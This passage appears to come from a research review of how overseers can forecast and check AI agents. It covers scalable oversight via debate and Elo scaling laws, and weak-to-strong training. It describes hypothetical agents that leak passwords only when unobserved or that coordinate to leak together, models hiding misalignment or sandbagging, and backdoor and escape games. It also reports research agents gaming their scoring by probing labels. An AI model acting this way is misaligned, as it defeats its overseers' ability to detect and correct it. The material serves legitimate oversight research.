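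They then had GPT-5.5 hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning that version's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Training on the full data raised the average rating by 0.13 and training on the cleaned data raised it by 0.09, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In conversations of up to ten turns, cleaning the data showed no benefit.

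An AUROC of 0.801 therefore shows that a forecaster can predict changes in how models answer questionnaires, but it is still unknown whether it can predict changes in how they behave. The benchmark also covers only supervised fine-tuning on datasets of about 1,000 examples, which the model learns to imitate. Nobody has tested the method on an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results and might produce different faults.

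### Predicting success on a single task

A company may also want to know whether its agent will succeed on the next ticket. The agent's average success rate isn't enough to predict this, because it gives every ticket the same forecast and so has an AUROC of 0.5. A better forecast has to account for the ticket's difficulty.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual a question is. GPT-4o rates each question's demands on these scales from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success.

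For example, a small DeepSeek model has an ability level of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, require levels of 2 and 1, and the model gets 90.5 percent of them right. The hard questions in OlymMATH require levels of around 4 and sometimes 5, and it gets 13.3 percent right. An overseer could have predicted which set would be harder by comparing these levels, without running the model on either set.

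To forecast results on single questions, the researchers trained a statistical model on each AI model's past results. Its inputs were the 18 demands and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. Over 15 models and about 16,000 questions, the average AUROC was 0.84 for questions like those in the record, 0.81 for new kinds of task and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. The probabilities were also well calibrated, with average gaps of 0.01 to 0.04 between forecast and observed frequencies.

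The overseer doesn't need to be able to answer the questions. In an earlier version of the study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), OpenAI's o1 answered 84 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o only 71 percent, yet forecasts for o1 based on GPT-4o's ratings reached an AUROC of 0.85. Judging how hard a question is can evidently be easier than answering it, which is encouraging for an overseer that is no more capable than its agent. But on new benchmarks the forecasts got worse mainly for reasoning models like o1, which most resemble today's agents.

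o1 was the strongest model in the study and is now far behind the frontier. The test questions are also too easy for current models, since very few reach level 5. A later set of tests has the same problem. None of the items in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reaches level 5 on any scale, and few reach level 4. If an agent can do nearly everything in the test, its profile can't show where it will start to fail.

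For coding agents, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapt item response theory, the method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Their formula for the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ + θₛ − β)),

where θₘ is the ability of the language model, θₛ is the contribution of the scaffold (the software that runs its commands and returns the results) and β is the difficulty of the task. If θₘ is 1.2 and θₛ is 0.3, the agent has a 73 percent chance on a task of difficulty 0.5 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 2.5. Because the model and the scaffold have separate scores, the overseer can make forecasts for a combination that nobody has tried, as long as each part has a record.

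Estimating the difficulty of a new task is harder. Ge and colleagues predict it from the problem statement, the state of the repository, a reference solution and the tests the solution must pass. Their predictions were significantly better than those based on each agent's average success rate on all four benchmarks they tried. The method suits benchmark designers, who already have the solutions, but the company has only the statement and the repository when the login ticket arrives.

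Researchers now have much larger records to learn from. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) draws on results for 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas including coding, web navigation and cybersecurity. But the data average only 1.2 attempts for each pairing of agent and task, so researchers can seldom tell whether an agent always solves a task or solves it half the time.

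### Agents that choose when to deviate

All these forecasts rely on future cases resembling past ones. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The four-signal forecaster relies on new models reacting to data much as earlier ones did. The ability profiles rely on task demands affecting success in new tasks as they did in old ones.

When the world changes for ordinary reasons, such as customers sending a new kind of ticket, the forecasts usually get worse gradually, so the overseer can notice the errors and collect new data. An agent that chooses when to misbehave poses a different problem.

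Suppose that on 10 of the next million tickets, the agent can be certain that the ticket is real and that nobody will check its work. On those ten it will leak a password. On every other ticket, including all the tests, its chance of a leak is about one in a billion. If the ten leaks were ordinary accidents, a random sample of 300,000 of the million tickets would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one. But the agent can be certain that those ten tickets are real, so none of them can be a test, however many tests the overseer runs.

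Extrapolating the tail doesn't help either. The method works because risk usually rises gradually from typical queries to the worst ones, so near misses in a small test give some warning. This agent has no near misses, because its elicitation probabilities in the tests are all tiny and almost equal. A line fitted to them would forecast that the worst of a million tickets is about as safe as the rest. Importance sampling would correctly estimate the agent's risk on the test tickets, but not on the tickets it will handle once deployed.

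The other forecasts have similar weaknesses. If training taught a model to hide its misalignment, it would give good answers to the multiple-choice questions, and a forecaster trained on those answers would learn to classify the dataset as safe. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated safety training against the same tests may encourage this concealment. An agent that deliberately failed difficult questions would get a low ability profile, and the overseer might wrongly conclude that it couldn't break into the password store.

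Even a correct estimate of how often agents misbehave can mislead overseers about how much harm to expect and when. If an agent leaks passwords by accident on 1 ticket in 10,000, most of the leaks will probably involve unimportant accounts, but an agent that chooses when to leak could do so equally often and expose only administrators' passwords. Copies of the same model might also wait for the same signal, such as the announcement that a newer model will replace them. A hundred agents that each leak one password a year would produce about two leaks a week if they acted independently, but if they all waited for the announcement, they could leak nothing for eleven months and then leak a hundred passwords in one day.

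The overseer can partly restore the assumption by inspecting a random sample of real tickets after the agent has finished them. Unless the agent can predict which tickets will be chosen, it can't behave better on those than on the others, so the sample gives a fair estimate of how often it misbehaved in ways inspection can detect. But the estimate covers only the period sampled. An agent waiting for a better opportunity would pass every inspection until it acted, and if it then leaked a password, the password would be public before the overseer inspected the ticket.

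## What scalable oversight experiments show about capability gaps

Inspecting finished tickets helps only if the overseer can tell a good patch from a bad one. Scalable oversight is research into how a weaker overseer can do this reliably for a stronger system. The overseer judges the finished patch, usually with help from other models, rather than predicting what the agent will write.

- In critique, a model lists the faults it finds in the patch, and the overseer checks whether they are real.
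- In debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts, and the overseer decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.
- In decomposition, the overseer splits the question into parts it can check separately, such as whether O'Neil can log in and whether the billing program still recognises the name.

Most experiments use a design called sandwiching. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the AI system as sitting between a non-expert, who judges its work, and an expert, whose answers show whether the non-expert judged correctly. The design needs a capability gap, so it reveals little directly about an overseer and agent of equal capability. An experiment that varies the size of the gap is more informative.

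### Separate ratings for overseers and agents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had 15 language models play four games against each other. In each game, one model was the overseer, which they call the Guard, and another was an agent trying to get past it, which they call the Houdini. They then rated the models with the Elo system from chess. Each model got one rating as an overseer, E_G, and another as an agent, E_H. The overseer's chance of winning is

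1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the agent has a 50 percent chance of winning. The chance rises to 64 percent with a 100-point advantage, 76 percent with 200 points and 91 percent with 400 points.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, partly because it may reward answers that people like rather than intelligence.

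They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model can't play properly and its rating stays flat. Above g₁, the rating rises in a straight line. Above a second level, g₂, the model plays as well as anyone can and the rating is flat again. If g is general ability, E₁ the lowest rating and α the slope of the line, the rating in the game is

E₁ + α × [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)],

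where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For example, if E₁ is 900, α is 2, g₁ is 1,100 and g₂ is 1,300, a model with a general rating of 1,200 has a game rating of 1,100. Any model above 1,300 has a game rating of 1,300.

All three stages appeared in a simple test game, Counting-to-21, in which two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play it. In the four oversight games, the researchers used a statistical test to decide how many of the stages the data supported.

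### The four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers act as overseers and try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. Greater general ability improved both the villagers' detection and the hidden player's deception, but it improved detection more.

In the debate game, two agents argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer, acting as judge, won by choosing the correct answer. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions. More capable debaters were not harder to judge, which makes sense because a stronger pair argues better on both sides. However, each set had only 20 questions.

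Backdoor Code is the experiment closest to our coding agent's work. The agent adds a hidden fault to a working program, and the overseer inspects the result. As general ability increased, the agents' ratings rose much faster than the overseers'. The more capable agents won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended, not because they disguised the faults better.

Wargames is a role-play about an AI company in which one model plays an AI trying to escape and another plays its monitor. Each submits five actions a month for five simulated months, and a narrator model decides what happens and whether the AI escapes. Models with greater general ability were better monitors, but they were about as good at escaping as weaker models. Engels and colleagues suggest that escape performance varied little because all the models used similar strategies.

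### Why equal ability doesn't mean even odds

Two equally capable models can have very different chances of winning if the game favours one side. In Counting-to-21, a perfect first player always beats a perfect second player by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21.

Oversight games can favor one side in the same way. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest agents barely succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against the weakest overseers. Since neither side's rating fell as general ability rose, an overseer facing an equally capable agent must generally have had the advantage. In Wargames, by contrast, the AI often escaped. An overseer therefore needs to know which kind of game it is playing as well as how capable its opponent is.

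An overseer's odds against an equally capable agent can also change as both improve. Suppose the overseer starts with a 100-point rating advantage, which gives it a 64 percent chance of winning. In this game, each point of general ability adds one point to an agent's rating but only half a point to an overseer's. If both gain 400 points of general ability, the agent's rating rises by 400 and the overseer's by 200. They are still equally capable, but the overseer is now 100 points behind and wins 36 percent of the time.

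In Backdoor Code, the agents' ratings rose more steeply than the overseers'. If that trend continued, an overseer would eventually lose its advantage over an equally capable agent. It may not continue, because an agent whose altered programs already work every time can't improve any further in that respect.

### Overseeing in steps

If an agent is much stronger than any model the company trusts, the company could try nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the company trusts the stronger model and has it oversee the next, and so on up to the agent. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

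In an example game, both slopes are 1, and the agent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and 200 points above it in the game. An agent with the same general ability as the overseer would therefore be 400 points lower in the game than this agent, or 200 points below the overseer. If the company divides the 400-point gap in general ability into n equal steps, the overseer's advantage in the game at each step is 200 − 400/n points.

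| Steps | General gap at each step | Overseer's advantage in the game | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | −200 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 133 | 67 | 59% | 21% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 64% | 17% |

Going from one step to two doubles the chance of success at each step, which just offsets the need for two successes. A third step raises that chance only from 50 to 59 percent, and the company then needs three successes. The gains keep shrinking because the chance at each step approaches a limit of 76 percent. Even if the steps were so small that overseer and agent were equally capable, the overseer would have only a 200-point advantage, which gives that 76 percent chance.

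The overseer's odds against an equal therefore limit how much nested oversight can achieve. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if the game gives the overseer no advantage over an equal. For example, when the overseer is 400 points behind in both general ability and the game, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps succeed 6 percent. In our example, if the overseer's advantage over an equal were 400 points instead of 200, two steps would still be best, but they would succeed 58 percent of the time. The company would gain more from making the agent's work easier to check than from adding steps.

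When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps is close to the general gap multiplied by ln(10)/400. For a gap of 1,500 points, this is 8.6 steps.

Even the favourable cases fall far short of normal engineering standards. Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators require a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. An overseer would need an advantage of about 1,600 Elo points to fail only once in 10,000 games.

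The calculation is also generous in two ways. It assumes that each success makes the next model trustworthy, although one successful inspection may reveal little about what a model will do later. It also assumes that the steps are independent, but models in the chain may share blind spots.

### Success rates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues applied this theory to their four games and estimated the chance of successfully overseeing an agent 400 points more capable than the overseer. The estimates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The chances were lower for even stronger agents.

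Debate's lead over the other games is misleading because the judge chooses between two answers and would succeed 50 percent of the time by tossing a coin. A rate of 51.7 percent means the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. The other games don't guarantee the overseer even odds, so their rates can fall much further.

All four figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 for a small Llama model to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o, a difference of 274 points. No overseer faced an agent 400 points above it, so the estimates depend on the fitted lines continuing unchanged beyond the data. Results for equally rated overseers and agents need no extrapolation, but they come from models that are now well out of date.

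### Who benefits from a debate

Later experiments suggest that the benefit of debate depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used the same debater throughout and measured each judge's accuracy on the topic beforehand, so any change in the capability gap came from the judge. Debate helped people correct their mistakes, but it didn't help the weaker AI judges correct theirs. A company therefore can't assume a method that works for human reviewers will also work for a cheap monitoring model.

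*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A weaker judge rewarded a stronger model's answers more accurately when a critic took part than when the judge read only the answer or heard from a single adviser. The two results may be compatible, because a critic might help a judge form an opinion even if it can't change one the judge already holds.

How well debate works also depends on why the judge is at a disadvantage. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, point out that most of the good results for debate come from experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge can read everything and is simply less capable, debate sometimes does worse than having the judge answer alone. They conclude that hiding a text is a poor substitute for a real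 capability gap.

When an overseer is as capable as its agent, missing information may be the main problem. After an hour on the login ticket, the coding agent has read files that the overseer could understand but hasn't had time to open. The hidden-text experiments, though a weak guide to superhuman agents, may therefore be a better guide to agents as capable as their overseers.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions before they debated, and found them more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. This helps the judge when the models' beliefs are true. But if both debaters are copies of the coding agent and wrongly believe that its patch is safe, the one assigned to attack the patch will argue less persuasively than the one defending it.

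### Judges who expect the agent to be right

An overseer usually knows the agent's answer and expects it to be correct. The overseer may then give too much weight to evidence for that answer, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this tendency affects people who oversee a language model.

In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This gave them no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

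In the second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and some also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Giving reviewers more time or better search tools may therefore make them more confident in a bad patch.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either alone. On questions of fact, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked for longer about harder questions, but the pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know and otherwise accept the model's answer.

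Deferring to a model on every question you can't answer can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. They get about 55 right. The model gets 75 percent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they get 85 right (40 + 45) without detecting any of the model's mistakes. If the model improves until it also knows those 40 answers, it gets 85 right by itself and the person adds nothing.

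An overseer and an agent of equal capability could still gain from this strategy if they know different things. To show that a method does more than combine their knowledge, an experiment has to compare it with accepting the agent's answer. Many debate experiments don't make this comparison properly because they assign the agent the wrong answer half the time. Accepting its answer then gives only 50 percent accuracy, which is much easier to beat than the 75 percent a real model might achieve.

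Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. It found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, and usually did better than either alone when the people were better.

### Resolving the disagreement first

A debater assigned an answer has to defend it even if the answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues let the models change their answers, in a method they call disagreement resolution.

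1. Two models, called consultants, give different answers and explain them.
2. Each reads the other's explanation and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree.
3. Each decides whether to keep its own answer or adopt the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns.
5. The judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with standard debate. The researchers considered only questions where the consultants disagreed and one was right, so standard debate did no better than choosing between their answers at random, which would be right 50 percent of the time.

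The judge's accuracy is roughly T + qD, where T is the share of cases in which the consultants agree on the right answer, D is the share in which they still disagree, and q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly when they disagree. Suppose that T is 55 percent, D is 20 percent, and the consultants agree on the wrong answer in the remaining 25 percent. If the judge can only guess when they disagree, q is 50 percent and the judge's accuracy is 65 percent. In a standard debate, the consultants never agree, so the judge's accuracy is q, or 50 percent.

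With a better judge, debate can outperform disagreement resolution. If q is 80 percent, debate gives 80 percent and disagreement resolution gives 71 percent, because under disagreement resolution the judge never reviews the 25 percent of cases in which the consultants agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution has an advantage only when the judge is weak compared with the consultants, so an overseer as capable as its advisers should test both methods.

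They also prove that a guaranteed benefit from consultants requires at least one of them to be more capable than the judge. This guarantee is strong, since no form of discussion may make the judge worse and at least one must make it better. A particular discussion can still help a judge advised by its equals. The theorem also treats capability as a single number that determines accuracy, so it doesn't account for equals who know different things.

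Disagreement resolution depends on the consultants being honest. If they agree most of the time, the judge has little influence on the result, so two dishonest consultants could get a faulty patch accepted by agreeing that it was safe. Jiang and colleagues say debate is similarly vulnerable to dishonest models.

### Arguments too complex to check

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake in an argument that nobody has time to check. Suppose it defends the coding agent's patch with a 100-step argument in which one step is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step. Every step it asks the judge to examine looks sound, so the judge may side with the dishonest debater.

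Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address this problem. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true, without having to find the mistake. The prover then has to challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that step.

In our example, the estimator can give each step a 99 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the argument no longer supports the patch. To win, the prover has to show that particular estimates are too low, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

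Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent, so the result suits equally capable debaters. But the proof requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising the estimate for each step from 99 to 99.9 percent would raise the chance that every step is true from 37 to 90 percent. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on every step in a long chain, and for some true claims it may not find one. Jiang and colleagues list the method among attempts to protect honest debaters, but they think the judge still has difficulty verifying arguments.

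### From role-played games to real agents

In several of these games, the overseer knows it has an opponent. Every villager in Mafia knows that one player is lying, and the monitor in Wargames has instructions to prevent an escape. But a company's overseer mostly sees honest work. Suppose the coding agent hides a fault in 1 of every 1,000 patches, and the overseer flags all of these along with 5 percent of the honest patches. Out of 10,000 patches, it will flag 10 bad ones and about 500 good ones. Reviewers who find nothing wrong with 98 percent of the flagged patches may soon stop looking carefully, and we can't observe this in a game with a guaranteed villain.

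The agents in the games are also instructed to misbehave. Engels and colleagues warn that a model that can describe a clever escape may not be able to carry it out, and they consider it too early to draw conclusions from the high escape rates in Wargames. The results could also understate a model's ability to escape, since it may play a villain half-heartedly. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the game.

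In a blog post about the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers suggest that more realistic games could be used to estimate the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. To make that estimate, the company would also need to know how often an agent tries, which could differ between two agents with the same rating in Backdoor Code. If an overseer misses 90 percent of attempts to hide a fault, an agent that tries on 1 ticket in 1,000 will succeed about 900 times in a million tickets, and one that tries on 1 in 100,000 will succeed about 9 times.

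## What weak-to-strong training experiments show

An overseer can also help train the agent instead of inspecting its finished patches. Suppose a small model labels 10,000 old patches as safe or faulty and gets many of them wrong, and the company then trains a much stronger model on those labels. The strong model might copy the mistakes, or it might learn what the labels were meant to capture and judge patches better than the small model does. Researchers call this second outcome weak-to-strong generalisation.

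*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) introduced the standard experiment, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

1. The researchers train a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and measure its accuracy on new questions.
2. The supervisor labels a fresh set of questions, and the researchers train a large model, the student, on those labels.
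3. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the best they expect from the student.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. The score is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling model despite the bad labels, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor.

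### The results from 2023

Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | With larger students |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rose |
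| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Fell |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed low |

The last of the three tasks, reward modelling, is the closest to how developers train chatbots to behave well. The poor result on this task led the researchers to doubt that ordinary training on human judgements would be enough for superhuman models.

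Some changes to the training helped, though none worked in every setting. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. On the language questions, this raised the PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the weakest supervisor and strongest student, but it did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. Training a series of intermediate models, each on the previous one's labels, helped in chess but not in reward modelling.

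The results may also be too optimistic. The large models had probably read material much like the test questions during pretraining, but nobody has written down superhuman answers for a future model to read. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily than the large models copied a small model's.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

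With unlimited data, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would become a copy of its supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in reward modelling. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from its theory that developers should avoid training the student for too long.

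But a student can fit every wrong label in its training data and still do better on new questions. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain this by comparing what the two models can represent internally. Their theory treats training as fitting a simple linear function to a model's existing representations. Let y be the list of correct answers. Training the supervisor on y keeps roughly the part it can represent, P_w y, where P_w is a matrix that filters out the rest. The student then keeps the part of those labels that it can represent, P_s P_w y. Training on the correct answers would have given it P_s y, so the weak labels cost it

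P_s y − P_s P_w y = P_s(I − P_w)y,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves y unchanged. This is the part of the correct answer that the student could have learned and the supervisor left out. If the supervisor makes mistakes that don't correspond to anything in the student's main representations, the student won't repeat them on new questions.

The size of the matrix P_s(I − P_w) can be calculated without knowing any correct answers. In experiments whose supervisors included 150 small transformers and 28 language models, Xue and colleagues found that the matrix's size correlated strongly with students' real error rates, even where the supervisor's size predicted them poorly. An overseer with access to both models' activations could therefore predict which of several supervisors would produce the most accurate student, but not which questions that student would get wrong.

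*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement, on the same scale, is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. Anyone can measure disagreement without an answer key, but to infer improvement from it they would need to know that the assumptions hold, since a student can also disagree with its supervisor because the student is wrong.

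All of this relies on the student already having useful knowledge. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when that knowledge appears, using copies of two models saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy on labels from a model with about a billion parameters. The earliest copies, including about the first 15 of Pythia, essentially failed to beat their supervisors. Later copies improved until their accuracy levelled off. Yao and colleagues call pretraining essential, though they acknowledge theoretical work in which students beat their supervisors without it. For language models, at least, the labels seem mainly to bring out what the student already knows, so an overseer who reads only the labels misses much of what will determine the student's behaviour.

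### When the student ends up worse

The standard experiment draws all its questions from the same source. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, instead trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label corrupted ones, testing 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 kinds, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative.

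Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student first learns from the examples on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as training continues. RAVEN beat the best alternative by 33 to 57 percent on shifted data, depending on the type of task. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although the method doesn't specify in advance which one that is.

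Misleading patterns in the data can also cause failures. A model might learn to recognise cows by the pasture behind them and then misjudge a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how the share of such atypical cases affects the student. In their theory, a student with enough labels always beats its supervisor if the share is the same in both models' training data. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares. If atypical cases make up 40 percent of the supervisor's data but 10 percent of the student's, and they differ enough from typical ones, the student may fail to beat the supervisor however many labels it gets.

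Giving a student more balanced data can reduce its gains when its supervisor is biased. Suppose long patches were usually faulty in the past, and the supervisor has learned to judge patches by their length. If the company trains the student on a balanced set, with plenty of good long patches and faulty short ones, the supervisor will mislabel many of these. In experiments on four sets of images, Liu and colleagues found that students of biased supervisors gained less as their own data became more balanced. Retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, with a method less sensitive to wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

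### Using debate to improve the labels

The strong model can also help the supervisor before the supervisor labels anything. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had a strong model debate each question and gave the arguments to weak models as they trained. They then trained the strong model on the weak models' combined labels. This worked better than the earlier methods on OpenAI's language questions.

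A critic may stop helping when it is no better than the judge at assessing answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, adding a critic improved a weaker judge's marking of coding and logic answers in only three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. It made no significant difference in the other two, where the critic told right answers from wrong ones about as well as the judge did, even though the critic's model was better at solving the problems. For example, gpt-oss-120B solved 68 percent of the coding problems and its judge solved 59 percent.

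Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited also used the most capable models. But the result suggests that an overseer should compare its ability to judge patches with the critic's, rather than its ability to write them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar pattern from training a model with debate. Letting the first debater reply to its critic helped when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning, but not when it was at full strength.

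### Claude agents as researchers

In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to its own AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters to train a student with 4 billion to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

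The agents' methods didn't always work outside the original test. The best one also worked on maths and coding questions, but another worked on maths and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 result may partly reflect methods that happened to suit that test.

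Some agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On the coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had steered the agents towards high scores by choosing the goal and designing the scoring, but none of them had predicted these tricks. The agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

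### Steering without foresight

In these experiments, the supervisor changes how the student behaves without working through the student's computation, and the student often produces correct answers that the supervisor couldn't have found. Steering an agent therefore doesn't require simulating it, but a supervisor that has steered its student well may still be unable to predict what the student will do.

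The supervisor does have one easy forecast, which is that the student will give the same answer it would give itself. The accuracy of this forecast is the rate at which the two models agree, and the PGR doesn't determine that rate. In the earlier example, the supervisor was right on 60 of 100 questions and the student on 72. If each question has two possible answers, all of these cases give a PGR of 0.6:

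| Supervisor's mistakes the student corrects | Right answers the student gets wrong | Questions on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 88 |
| 16 | 4 | 80 |
| 28 | 16 | 56 |

In the first case, the supervisor can predict most of the student's answers. In the last, it does little better than a coin toss.

Burns and colleagues found that after plain training, students consistently agreed with their supervisors at high rates, often above the supervisor's own accuracy. But larger students agreed less, especially on questions the supervisor had got wrong. The easy forecast, that a student will give its supervisor's answer, therefore becomes less accurate as the student gets further ahead, and it fails whenever the student corrects the supervisor. Burns and colleagues also left open whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's error rate without correct answers. The measure from Xue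 and colleagues partly solves this problem for error rates, but not for single questions.

Predicting an agent's actions during a task is even harder. The students mostly chose between two answers, while a coding agent takes hundreds of steps. A supervisor that can predict how the agent will judge a finished patch may not be able to predict which commands the agent will run to write one.

### What equal pairs would need

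The PGR can't be used when the supervisor and student are equally capable. Its formula divides by the ceiling minus the supervisor's accuracy, which is zero if both models reach 80 percent after training on correct answers. The PGR is also unreliable when they are nearly equal. Suppose the supervisor scores 79 percent and the ceiling is 80. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a measured accuracy by about 1.3 points. A student that scores 78 percent has a PGR of −1, and one that scores 81 percent has a PGR of 2.

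Results for unequal pairs give only indirect evidence about equal ones. Students agree with their supervisors more as the capability gap narrows, and in Liu and colleagues' theory, a student gains less when it represents the data the same way as its supervisor. If these trends continue, a student equal to its supervisor will copy it more closely, which would make the student easier to predict but more likely to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. But two equally accurate models that have learned different things might behave quite differently.

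An experiment on equal pairs would have to measure the supervisor's forecasts as well as the student's accuracy.

1. The researchers choose two models that do equally well with the same computing time, both at doing the task and at judging other models' work.
2. They train one on the other's labels.
3. For each new case, the supervisor states the probability that the student will depart from the answer it would give itself. It also forecasts how often this will happen overall. For a coding agent, it could forecast whether the agent will edit a test file and whether customers will be able to log in afterwards.
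4. The researchers compare these forecasts with what the student does, using the Brier score and AUROC.
5. They repeat the test on unfamiliar kinds of cases, and with pairs that are equally accurate but make more or less similar mistakes.

The forecasts would also have to beat a simple baseline, such as always predicting agreement.
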